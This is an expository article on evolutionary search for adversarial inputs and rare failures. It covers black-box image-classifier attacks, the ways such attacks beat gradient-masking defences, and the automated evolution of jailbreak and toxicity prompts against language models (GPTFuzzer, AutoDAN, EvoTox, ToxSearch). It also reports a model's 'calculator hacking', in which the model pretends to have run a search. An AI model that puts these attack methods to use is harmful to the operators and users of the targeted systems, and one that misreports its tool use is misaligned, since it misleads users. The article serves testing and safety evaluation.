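# Evolutionary search for adversarial inputs and rare behaviours in neural networks

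## The search problem and the evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search is a trial-and-error method for hard search problems. It scores a set of candidate solutions, drops the weak ones, makes slightly altered copies of the strong ones, and repeats. Engineers use it for timetables, control systems and design. People who test neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than written rules) use it to look for inputs on which a network fails, such as an image that a classifier mislabels or a prompt that draws a harmful or absurd answer from a language model. The method needs only the network's outputs, and it can find failures so rare that random testing might take millions of attempts to find one.

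Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, date the idea of applying Darwin's principles to automated problem solving to the 1950s. In the 1960s, Fogel and Holland in the United States, and Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany, separately developed three versions of it, which researchers began to treat as variants of one technique in the early 1990s. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the separate history of attacks on learned models through 2004 work on spam filters to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to deceive neural networks.

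### The target set and the score

A search problem starts with a *model under test* and an *input space*, the set of all inputs the tester will consider. For an image classifier, this might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel; for a language model, it might be every prompt up to some length. The tester then specifies a failure, and all the inputs that produce it make up the *target set*, A.

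An input is either in A or not, which gives a search little guidance. The *score* (called fitness in the evolutionary literature) is a number that measures how close an input comes to the failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers the testing of aircraft, cars and robots, where a common score for collisions is the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles come to each other. If two simulated encounters both end safely, the one with the smaller miss distance is the better place to search next.

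Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do the same for text. They study over-generation, where a response runs on far too long and wastes computation. The score is the number of tokens in the response (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and A contains every prompt whose response reaches a chosen length, so A shrinks as that length increases. They also study responses that loop. For sequences of two, three and four tokens, they divide the number of distinct sequences in the response by the total number of sequences of that length. The score is 1 minus the product of these three fractions, so it is 0 for a response with no repeats and close to 1 for a response that keeps repeating a single phrase.

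No such formula measures how harmful an answer is, so testers often use a second model, called a *judge*, to grade it. Judges make mistakes, and a search for high scores will find those mistakes along with the real failures. The same happens with other automatic scores. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) gives an example from the neighbouring field of evolving computer programs with language models. Re-running the candidate programs as a check removed a fivefold headline result, and with it the ranking of methods on that task.

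Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can trigger a behaviour on one call and not on the next. Eshra and colleagues remove this randomness by always taking the model's most likely next token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) keeps it and gives each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour. A prompt can then count as a member of A when that probability exceeds a threshold. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead fixes one input and studies the model's possible outputs, so A is a set of outputs.

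### Adversarial inputs and rare behaviours

A failure is rare only relative to some distribution of inputs (or outputs), which the tester has to state. This is the *reference distribution*. The *base rate*, p, is the probability that a random draw from it lands in the target set A. The same target set can have very different base rates under different distributions.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real traffic as their reference distribution. They take de-identified ChatGPT conversations, let an unreleased model write the next response, and count the failures. One behaviour they track is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. After GPT-5.4's release it occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, so p was about 0.00035. Eshra and colleagues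 use an artificial distribution. They draw a random vector, map it into a separate language model's token embedding space, and string together the nearest tokens. Anyone can reproduce this distribution and test different models on it. However, the resulting p applies to those synthetic prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as the rate users would encounter.

An adversarial input is one that somebody built to cause an error. NIST defines it as an input that resembles an ordinary sample but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. A rare behaviour is one that ordinary use seldom triggers, and it can occur without an attacker. Nobody set out to make GPT-5.4 misuse its browser, for example. A photograph with a carefully computed pattern of noise may have practically no chance of coming out of a camera, so its contribution to p under ordinary photography is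 negligible, but an attacker who can compute the pattern can still use it. A tester can also build inputs to bring out a rare behaviour. If this works, it proves that the behaviour is reachable, but not how often ordinary users reach it.

### Independent sampling as the baseline

The plainest way to look for a failure is to draw inputs one by one from the reference distribution, learning nothing between draws. Each draw misses A with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence

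P(at least one hit in n draws) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p draws, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about 3 million. One million draws would produce one hit on average, but the chance of seeing any is only 63%. Calculator hacking, at its rate in real use, would take about 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and note that a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to contain it. The formula gives a chance of a little under 10%.

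If the tester fixes the prompts in advance and samples one response to each, the chance of a hit differs from prompt to prompt, so Jones and colleagues replace (1 − p)^n with the product of the terms (1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt i. They also point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a base rate of one in a million, a test of a thousand queries misses the failure 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries produce about a thousand cases of it.

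Independent sampling needs no score, cannot get stuck, and gives an unbiased estimate of p from the share of hits. But it doesn't use near misses to guide later samples. Corso and colleagues call random search inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, and recommend a cost function that biases the search towards less safe cases. Evolutionary search is one way to use such a function. It can help only where scores rise as inputs get closer to A. If every input outside A scored the same, selection could not favour any of them, and independent sampling would do as well and be simpler.

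### One generation, step by step

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) gives a compact version of the whole loop. The attack alters a photograph slightly to make a classifier assign it to a wrong class t, chosen beforehand.

The search begins with a *population* of N candidates. Eiben and Schoenauer say the usual method is to sample the search space at random, as uniformly as possible. Some practitioners add known good solutions, which risks steering the search into the wrong region. GenAttack starts with N copies of the original photograph, each with a little random noise added.

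The search then scores each candidate, which takes one *query*, a single call to the model under test. GenAttack's score is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to class t, minus the logarithm of the highest probability it gives to any other class. The score is positive exactly when t is the most probable class, so the boundary of the target set is at zero. The search stops when the best candidate scores above zero or the query budget runs out. For small images, GenAttack used a budget of 100,000 queries and a population of six, which allows more than 16,000 generations. By comparison, independent sampling with 100,000 draws reaches a 95% chance of success only if p is at least 3 in 100,000.

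*Selection* decides which candidates become parents. GenAttack draws them at random with a probability that rises with their score. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that when selection is proportional to score, one outstanding candidate can quickly take over the population. The more common remedy is a tournament, which picks a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. Either way, selection only changes how many copies each candidate gets and doesn't create new candidates.

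New candidates come from crossover and mutation. *Crossover* combines two parents; in GenAttack, the child takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, more often from the fitter. Researchers argued for years over whether crossover matters. Eiben and Schoenauer report the settled view that it depends on the problem, and that crossover is useful when a mixture of two candidates is meaningful. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes a successful attack that has no separate crossover step.

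*Mutation* is a random change to a candidate. GenAttack adds noise to a small share of the pixels, then clips the result to keep every pixel within the allowed distance of its original value. Without some large mutations, the search may never reach parts of the input space, but too many turn it into a random walk, so Eiben and Schoenauer want most children to be close to their parents. The children then replace most or all of the old population, which completes one *generation*, a round of variation, scoring and selection.

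The *target mass* is the share of the population inside the target set A. In an attack that stops at its first success, it stays at zero until that success. It becomes interesting when the search continues and the population gathers in A.

### Keeping the best candidate

Mutation can make good candidates worse, so searches usually protect them through *elitism*, which means copying the best one or more unchanged into the next generation. GenAttack copies only the best one. In the one-pixel attack, each child competes only with its own parent and replaces it only by scoring higher, so the best score in the population never falls.

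In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph proved that a standard genetic algorithm with mutation, crossover and score-proportional selection, but no elitism, does not converge to the best possible solution. In every generation, the chance of losing that solution, if the population has it, stays above some fixed positive number, and so does the chance of finding it again. Over an unlimited run, the algorithm therefore finds and loses the optimum infinitely often. If it stores a copy of the best solution found so far, the probability that the stored solution is optimal tends to one, even if the copy takes no part in breeding.

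The theorem applies to a search with unlimited time and gives no useful bound on how long a search takes. It also matters less for a search that stops on success, since such a search can't lose what it found. In that case, elitism preserves the near misses found along the way. However, descendants of the elite can crowd out other candidates and confine the population to one region early. Where the model's responses vary from call to call, a candidate that got one lucky score may also keep its place until the search scores it again.

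### Gradients, scores and decisions

The search methods a tester can use depend on their access to the network. With *white-box* access, the tester has full access to the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the input would change the output. The attacks of 2013 worked this way. With *black-box* access, the tester can only query the model. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns its confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final label.

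Evolutionary search is best suited to models that return scores. The one-pixel attack, for example, needs only the class probabilities. Because the search uses no gradients, it also works on systems where gradients can't be computed. Search is harder when the model returns only a decision, because all unsuccessful candidates look the same. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) addresses this with the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between inputs that fool the model and inputs that don't, rejecting unsuitable steps as it looks for a smaller change that still fools the model.

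The division fits language models loosely. Even when a company provides only the text of a response, the tester can get a graded score by counting its tokens or passing it to a judge. Eshra and colleagues use only prompts and responses.

Search effort is usually measured in queries, but query counts can be misleading when a language model also writes the mutations. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* argues for comparing evolutionary search and independent sampling at equal token budgets, because the number of tokens used per proposal varies between strategies. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared several pipelines for evolving programs with two simple methods, independent sampling from the language model and a sequential version of it. In all four domains, at equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat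 a purpose-built evolutionary pipeline. Those were searches for good programs, and the result may not carry over to searches for failures, but it is a reason to test simple baselines there too.

### Finding one failure, finding many kinds, measuring probability

A tester who wants *one failure* needs to find only one member of A. That member refutes the claim that the model never fails in this way, and anyone can check it with one query, or a few queries if the model's outputs are random. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification. They treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task, in which the score also depends on the reference distribution.

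Finding many kinds of failure is harder than finding one. A hundred near-identical prompts that exploit the same weakness amount to one discovery, and a developer who fixes that weakness may leave others in place. Nothing in an ordinary search directs it towards other weaknesses once it has found one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this problem in falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

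*Measuring how probable failure is* means estimating p. The selection that helps evolutionary search find failures also fills the population with them, so their share of the population is not an estimate of p. Nine in ten candidates may lie in A even when p is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Eshra and colleagues make the same distinction for automated red teaming, the machine-run search for prompts that cause harm, which finds extreme failures but whose results are not tied to any stated distribution.

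Williams and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts, taken from real use because they had made earlier models misbehave, predict changes in the rate of misbehaviour between releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance. Simulation on an ordinary sample of traffic predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time on the comparable cases.

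Papers on attacks usually report another measure, the success rate. If a search finds adversarial versions of 96 out of 100 photographs, its success rate is 96% with that particular budget and settings, but p could still be tiny for every one of those photographs. The success rate also varies by chance from run to run. Eiben and Schoenauer call the result of a single evolutionary run meaningless and say that typical experiments average over more than 15 independent runs that differ only in their starting population.

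## Evolving images that a classifier gets wrong

What an evolutionary search can find depends heavily on three choices the tester makes beforehand. The *encoding* is the list of numbers that represents a candidate. If no such list describes an image, the search can't reach it however long it runs. The mutation operator determines which images are one step away from the current ones, and the score determines which of those are kept. The best-known attacks on image classifiers use much the same loop and differ mostly in these choices. The networks they attacked between 2014 and 2022 are old, so the attacks' success rates are only of historical interest, but the effects of the design choices are still easy to see.

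### Confident labels for meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images without starting from a photograph, to see what evolution would produce if the only aim was a confident label. They used LeNet, which reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training images. An image's score for a category was the network's confidence that it belonged there. The search used a method called MAP-Elites, which pursued all the categories at once and kept the best image so far for each.

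The search used two encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel separately, which for ImageNet means three numbers for each of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers. With this encoding, the search starts from random static. Mutation initially changes each number with a probability of 10%, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One mutation to this network can affect the whole image in a coordinated way. For example, passing the horizontal position through a bell-shaped function makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine function makes a pattern repeat.

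On the digits, both encodings soon produced images that LeNet labelled with 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like digits to a person. On ImageNet, the CPPN encoding did much better than the direct encoding, with the same network and score. Its median confidence across the categories was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The direct encoding's median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it did reach 99% in 45 categories. A likely reason is that random changes to separate pixels mostly turn static into different static, while changes to a CPPN produce the edges, textures and repeated shapes that the network responds to.

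The score had just as much influence. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images because people on the website PicBreeder had bred them with the same kind of encoding, by choosing the pictures they liked. With a network's confidence as the score, the search instead produced red stitching on white for "baseball", and blue water and orange for "starfish". Such features distinguish one category from the other 999, and including the rest of the object did not raise the score. Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats. One explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offer is that ImageNet has so many breeds that an image with a high score for one tends to score highly for similar breeds too, which lowers the confidence.

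They also tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with the evolved images as an extra "fooling" category. For LeNet, this made no difference even after 15 rounds. For AlexNet, median confidence in a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the fooling category, so it had learned to recognise the style of CPPN images. The drop in confidence therefore shows that CPPN images had become less likely to fool it. A search with another encoding might still have succeeded.

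### Changing a single pixel

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses about the smallest encoding possible, with five numbers for the column and row of one pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The attack limits how many pixels change but not by how much, since the pixel can take any colour.

The search method is *differential evolution*, with a population of 400 and at most 100 generations. To make a child, it picks three different members of the population at random, x_a, x_b and x_c, and computes

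child = x_a + 0.5 (x_b − x_c).

The difference between two random members of the population sets the size of the mutation. Steps tend to be large while the population is scattered across the image and become small once its members have gathered around a promising pixel, so the step size needs no schedule set by hand.

Su and colleagues report success on 67.97% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and 16.04% of ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three networks on a version of the test set from the website Kaggle, in which some pictures are rotated, blurred or speckled with bad pixels. It includes pictures that the networks already misclassified, and an image counted as fooled if any of nine searches succeeded, one for each wrong class. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, the success rates were lower,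 at 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% for the three networks. The ImageNet figure comes from 105 images and one network, AlexNet, with the same search effort as for CIFAR-10 although the images had about 50 times as many pixels.

Enlarging the encoding to change three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against one of the CIFAR-10 networks from 68.71% to 86.53% on the Kaggle images. The score used in the search also affected how confident the networks were in the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the search raised the probability of a chosen wrong class, and the fooled networks gave that class an average confidence of about 74%. On ImageNet, the search only lowered the probability of the right class, and the average confidence in the winning wrong class was 22.91%. With 1,000 classes, that was still higher than the probability of any other class.

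### GenAttack and the price of a gradient

GenAttack changes every pixel a little, and was designed mainly to use fewer queries than ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), an attack that estimates the gradient by moving one pixel value up and down and comparing the results. A full estimate takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries for a single step on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 299 × 299 pixel inputs. ZOO therefore updates only some of the values at each step, but it still needs many queries.

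Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack and ZOO with a randomly chosen target class for each image, and limited the change in each pixel value to 5% of its range. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack succeeded for 96.5% of images with a median of 804 queries, and ZOO for 93.3% with a median of about 2.06 million. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, GenAttack succeeded on all 100 test images with a median of 11,081 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 18% with a median of 2.6 million. These medians cover only successful attacks, so ZOO's ImageNet median understates the queries it needs by excluding its hardest images.

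Much of the ImageNet result comes from two additions to the basic genetic algorithm. GenAttack evolves the noise at a lower resolution and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph, so that one number changes a patch of neighbouring pixels. It also reduces the rate and size of mutations whenever the best score has not improved for 100 generations. Without these additions, the median was 97,493 queries, almost nine times as many.

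Alzantot and colleagues also compare GenAttack with attacks that use better ways of estimating a gradient. They list a median of 14,737 queries for a 2018 attack based on natural evolution strategies and 13,099 for AutoZOOM, an improved form of ZOO. GenAttack needed 25% and 15% fewer, respectively. But the plain genetic algorithm needed more than six times as many queries as the natural evolution strategies attack, which adds noise to every pixel separately. GenAttack's lead over these two attacks therefore comes from its encoding and mutation schedule, not from its use of a genetic algorithm.

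Later work on encodings supports this. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) describes the perturbation as overlapping transparent shapes. A circle takes seven numbers (position, radius, colour and transparency), so 100 circles take 700, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The search keeps one candidate and replaces it when a mutated copy scores higher. It still had a higher success rate than GenAttack, AutoZOOM and the natural evolution strategies attack on three CIFAR-10 networks. The longer the search goes without an improvement, the more often it replaces values with random ones, whereas GenAttack reduces mutation when progress stalls. Both papers report good results, so a mutation rule that suits one encoding may not suit another.

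Some recent attacks do not search over pixels directly. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches the latent space of a generative model, the short lists of numbers that the model turns into pictures. The paper argues that pixel searches lack semantic guidance. A mutation in latent space can change something meaningful about the picture, such as the shape of an object. However, the search can find only pictures that the generator can produce.

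### Evolving a distribution instead of a list

The attacks described so far keep a list of candidates. Another family keeps a probability distribution over candidates, draws a new batch from it each generation, and shifts the distribution towards the better candidates.

*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) is the simplest version to write down. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, centre a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution on the current image x. A candidate is x + σε, where ε is a random noise pattern with one value per pixel and colour, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The search tries to raise the average score of the candidates,

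J(x) = E[s(x + σε)],

where s is the score, here the log probability of the target class. To improve J, the search needs its gradient with respect to x, and it can get this without differentiating the network. Moving x only changes how likely each candidate is, so it is enough to differentiate the Gaussian density, whose formula is known. For each candidate, the derivative of the log density is ε/σ. With n candidates this gives the estimate

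g = (1/(nσ)) × the sum of s(x + σε_i) ε_i over i = 1, …, n,

which is an average of the noise patterns, each weighted by the score it produced. The image then moves a step in the direction of g, and the attack clips the result as GenAttack does.

Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in opposite pairs, ε and −ε. The contribution of each pair is then

ε × (s(x + σε) − s(x − σε)) / (2σ),

which is the slope of the score in the direction ε, multiplied by that direction. So NES does the same kind of thing as ZOO, but along random directions that involve all the pixels at once, and it can take a useful step after trying far fewer directions than there are pixels. Over 1,000 images from each dataset, with a cap of a million queries, it reached the chosen class for 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images (4,910 queries on average) and 99.2% of ImageNet images (24,780 on average).

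Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the method to networks that return scores only for their ten most likely classes. The target class was usually missing from this list, so the search had no score to increase. They solved this by starting from a photograph of the target class and gradually moving it towards the original image while keeping the target class in the top ten. This worked for 95.5% of images but took about 104,000 queries on average. The 2018 version of the work, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, extended the attack to networks that return only a ranked list of labels or a single label.

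*CMA-ES*, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns the shape of the distribution. In every generation it draws λ candidates from a Gaussian with mean m, overall step size σ and covariance matrix C, which records how far the draws spread in each direction and which pixel values vary together. It ranks the candidates and moves the mean towards the better half:

new m = m + c × the sum of w_i (x_i − m) over the better half,

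where x_i is the candidate of rank i, c is a learning rate, and the weights w_i are proportional to log((λ + 1)/2) − log i. With 23 candidates, the best one gets about a quarter of the total weight and the eleventh less than 1%. CMA-ES then adjusts σ and C as well, so that the next draws spread further in directions that have produced good candidates.

NES uses the size of each score, whereas CMA-ES needs only the ranking. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used this to let people do part of the ranking. Their classifier returned only a label, and participants picked the images that looked closest to the original, so the method needed no formula for visual similarity. Populations of at most 20 were enough to find misclassified images on three small datasets, so a participant had to answer only about ten questions.

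The size of the matrix C is a problem for large images. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the full matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. Attacks on ImageNet therefore simplify the matrix, lower the resolution of the noise, or both.

### When the network returns only a label

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label normally changes only at the decision boundary, the border between two classes. A search that sees only labels therefore has to work close to that boundary.

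*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, an attack that uses CMA-ES in this setting. DACES looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. It minimises the Euclidean distance between the candidate and the original image, plus a very large penalty if the network still gives the right label. This score works well once the population has members on both sides of the boundary. If every candidate still gets the right label, they all carry the same penalty and differ only in distance, so selection would favour those nearest the original when the search needs to move away from it. DACES therefore starts with the distribution centred on the original and keeps the centre fixed while it increases the step size every generation. Normal selection begins when a candidate first gets a wrong label.

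The other new part saves queries. The attacker can compute the distance to the original without querying the network. While the population is still far from the original, DACES treats all its members as misclassified and checks only the nearest one. When that one gets the right label, the population is close to the boundary, and DACES starts checking the members that carry most of the weight, usually about 30% of the population. Once three quarters of those get the right label, it checks every member. According to Duwe and colleagues, this allows 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

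Each attack had 30,000 queries per image, on 200 correctly classified images for each of seven ImageNet networks and four networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Three of the ImageNet networks had been through adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. DACES used a population of 23 in most runs, and the results average ten runs with different random seeds. The tests compared DACES with four other attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack uses labels near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, then moves in that direction. CGBA-H searches along a semicircle between the original and a point on the boundary. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) had named CGBA-H and the related method CGBA as the state of the art. The Triangle Attack also relies on geometry, and (1+1)-CMA-ES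 is an evolutionary search with one parent and one child.

The table shows the size of each attack's perturbation, summed over the whole run. Lower is better, so an attack does well by finding small perturbations early.

| Attack | ImageNet average | CIFAR-100 average | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 146,325 | 40,819 | 25.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 186,050 | 36,100 | not comparable |
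| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 255,207 | 90,818 | 300.5 |
| Triangle Attack | 257,215 | 85,331 | 126.0 |
| CGBA-H | 303,547 | 32,021 | 75.2 |

DACES has the best ImageNet average, but the average hides a clear pattern. It came first on all four networks of the ResNet type, while CGBA-H beat it on the other three, by a factor of two on a vision transformer (a newer type of network). On CIFAR-100 it was third. There, HopSkipJumpAttack's total was less than a third of DACES's on each of the three convolutional networks, the older type that includes the ResNets. Duwe and colleagues also tuned the settings of DACES automatically and ran the rivals with their original settings, which may account for part of its lead. Its speed is a more secure advantage, since it can process a whole population on a graphics chip at once. (HopSkipJumpAttack ran on an ordinary processor, where it was about 9% slower than DACES.)

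The best evidence that DACES adds something new is its effect when combined with the other four attacks. If an attacker ran all five on each ImageNet image and kept the smallest perturbation, the average size would be 1.44, compared with 2.26 without DACES. So DACES finds small perturbations on many images where the other attacks do not.

### When a population helps

Papers on image attacks often compare evolutionary methods with "random search", but they seldom use the term for independent sampling. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses it for hill climbing, which proposes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. This is an evolutionary search with a population of one. SimBA and the Square Attack, two widely used attacks described in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), are both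 forms of hill climbing. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds it to the image or subtracts it.

Su and colleagues compared their attack with something close to independent sampling, repeatedly changing one random pixel to a random colour. On two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, this worked for 49.7% and 41.7% of the Kaggle images, against 68.7% and 71.7% for differential evolution. On the third, VGG16, the figures were 15.6% and 63.5%. As one would expect, the evolutionary search helped most where random pixels seldom worked. The paper describes the random search both as 100 tries per image and as having the same 80,000 evaluations as differential evolution. If 100 is right, part of the gap comes from differential evolution having more evaluations.

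Two studies from 2025 and 2026 compare population methods. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) tests a method that keeps a population of separate points. Each step computes an average of the points, weighted heavily towards those that do well. It then moves every point part of the way towards this average and adds noise in proportion to the point's distance from it, so points far from the average keep exploring. If the points instead jump all the way to the average and scatter around it with equal noise, the method becomes almost the same as NES. Roith and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and suitable settings, this version and NES both approximate a gradient step. Their experiments therefore come close to a direct test of whether keeping a spread-out population helps.

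The spread-out population did well only on the easier attacks. It beat NES and the other evolution strategies on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks and on ImageNet attacks that accepted any wrong label, but it was the worst method on targeted ImageNet attacks, where the search has to reach one class out of a thousand. One possible reason is that in a space of 150,000 dimensions, a few dozen scattered points give little information about where to search next, whereas samples around a single point give a usable direction.

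The usual argument for using a population is that a single search can get stuck on a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though better ones exist. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) tried to show that the attack problem has many such optima. They ran a simple local search on the same images many times with different random seeds, and it ended with different perturbations, some better than others. The local search raises random pixels until the label changes and then trims them back one by one, so its result depends on which pixels it picked and the order in which it trimmed them. The different results are therefore only limited evidence of many optima, because the search would end in different places even if the score had just one.

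Zarzecki and Arabas then ran several evolutionary algorithms and other population methods, each with a population of 500 and a limit of 500 iterations. On CIFAR-10, the choice of method mattered less than how far each pixel could change. With a limit of 1% of the pixel range, all the methods failed almost completely. With 10% or 20%, most of them fooled the network on most images. In the 1% setting without a penalty on perturbation size, differential evolution and the genetic algorithm each succeeded in 2.6% of cases, but the average number of iterations to the first success was exactly 1, so these successes came from the random starting noise and not from evolution.

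The label-only experiments suggest a similar dependence on the problem. DACES, which uses a population of 23, did much better on ImageNet than (1+1)-CMA-ES, which uses one parent and one child. But (1+1)-CMA-ES did slightly better on the three convolutional CIFAR-100 networks at the same budget. The two methods also differ in other ways, including their query-saving rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the population.

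Large populations are hard to justify on this evidence when the main concern is the number of queries. Each extra candidate adds a query to every generation, and Alzantot and colleagues chose GenAttack's small population as the best compromise after trying different sizes on 20 images. A population seems most useful when random changes rarely succeed but the score still gives some guidance, or when a network can evaluate many candidates in parallel and time matters more than queries. Improving the encoding has often helped more than enlarging the population.

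### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make a network's gradient useless without making its answers more reliable. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis which found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference relied on this effect.

For example, a defence might round each image to fewer colour levels before passing it to the classifier. The rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the output stays exactly the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. ZOO has the same problem because it compares the outputs for two nearly identical images. The adversarial images still exist, however. Mutations large enough to survive the rounding can cross the flat regions that stop a gradient method and produce different scores, which selection can use.

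GenAttack's results fit this explanation. On ImageNet, it fooled the classifier on 95% of images despite the reduction of colour levels, with a median of 16,301 queries, compared with 11,081 without a defence. Against JPEG compression, which also discards small differences, it succeeded on 89% with a median of 23,822 queries, although each pixel was allowed to change three times as much in this test. ZOO succeeded on 8% of images against the reduction of colour levels and on none against JPEG compression.

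Randomness is more of an obstacle. One defence drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same candidate gets a different score on every call. To compensate, GenAttack averaged the results of 32 queries for each candidate. It succeeded for 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again with the larger pixel limit, but the median number of queries rose to about 188,000. If the network wasn't retrained, the defence also cut its accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40%.

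Alzantot and colleagues say that gradient-estimating attacks such as NES can't be applied directly to defences based on rounding. This seems too strong for NES, which differentiates the Gaussian density rather than the network. The average score over a cloud of noisy images changes smoothly even when the score itself jumps, so NES should still find a direction if the noise is wide compared with the rounding steps. Success depends on comparing images that are far enough apart, which both NES and a genetic algorithm can do.

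## Evolving prompts for language models

A search over images can always try a smaller change, because pixel values are numbers. Text has no natural small step, because no word is halfway between two others. Differential evolution subtracts one candidate from another and adds part of the difference to a third, which can't be done with sentences. Changing a single word can leave the meaning of a request intact, reverse it or make the request unreadable.

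Searches over prompts often avoid this problem by having a second language model write the changes. For a mutation, this model receives a parent prompt and an instruction, such as to rephrase it, and its output is the child. For a crossover, it receives two parents and an instruction to combine them. The children are mostly readable sentences, so the search spends less effort on nonsense. However, the tester can control how much a prompt changes only through the wording of the instruction, and the second model sometimes refuses.

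The score is also less reliable than it was for images. A classifier without a randomised defence gives the same probabilities every time it is run on the same image, but when a language model's responses are sampled, the same prompt can score high on one call and low on the next. The judge that assigns the score also makes systematic errors.

### From GPTFuzzer to EvoTox

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN both appeared in 2023. GPTFuzzer starts from prompts that people wrote to bypass a model's safety training and transforms them automatically. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) cites success rates above 85% for GPTFuzzer against ChatGPT and Llama 2. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that recombines sentences and paragraphs. It scores prompts using the token probabilities of the model under test, so it needs access to more than the response text.

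*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoTox, which needs only the tested model's responses. It keeps one parent prompt, has a language model rephrase it in five ways, and replaces the parent if the best of the five scores at least as high as the parent.

### ToxSearch, step by step

ToxSearch looks for prompts that draw toxic responses, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that would make people leave a discussion. Shelar and Desell tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used the same model to write new prompts. Each run started from the same 100 questions, sampled at random from 2,481 harmful questions in two public datasets. Because the search began with harmful requests, its results don't measure how often ordinary users would see toxic responses.

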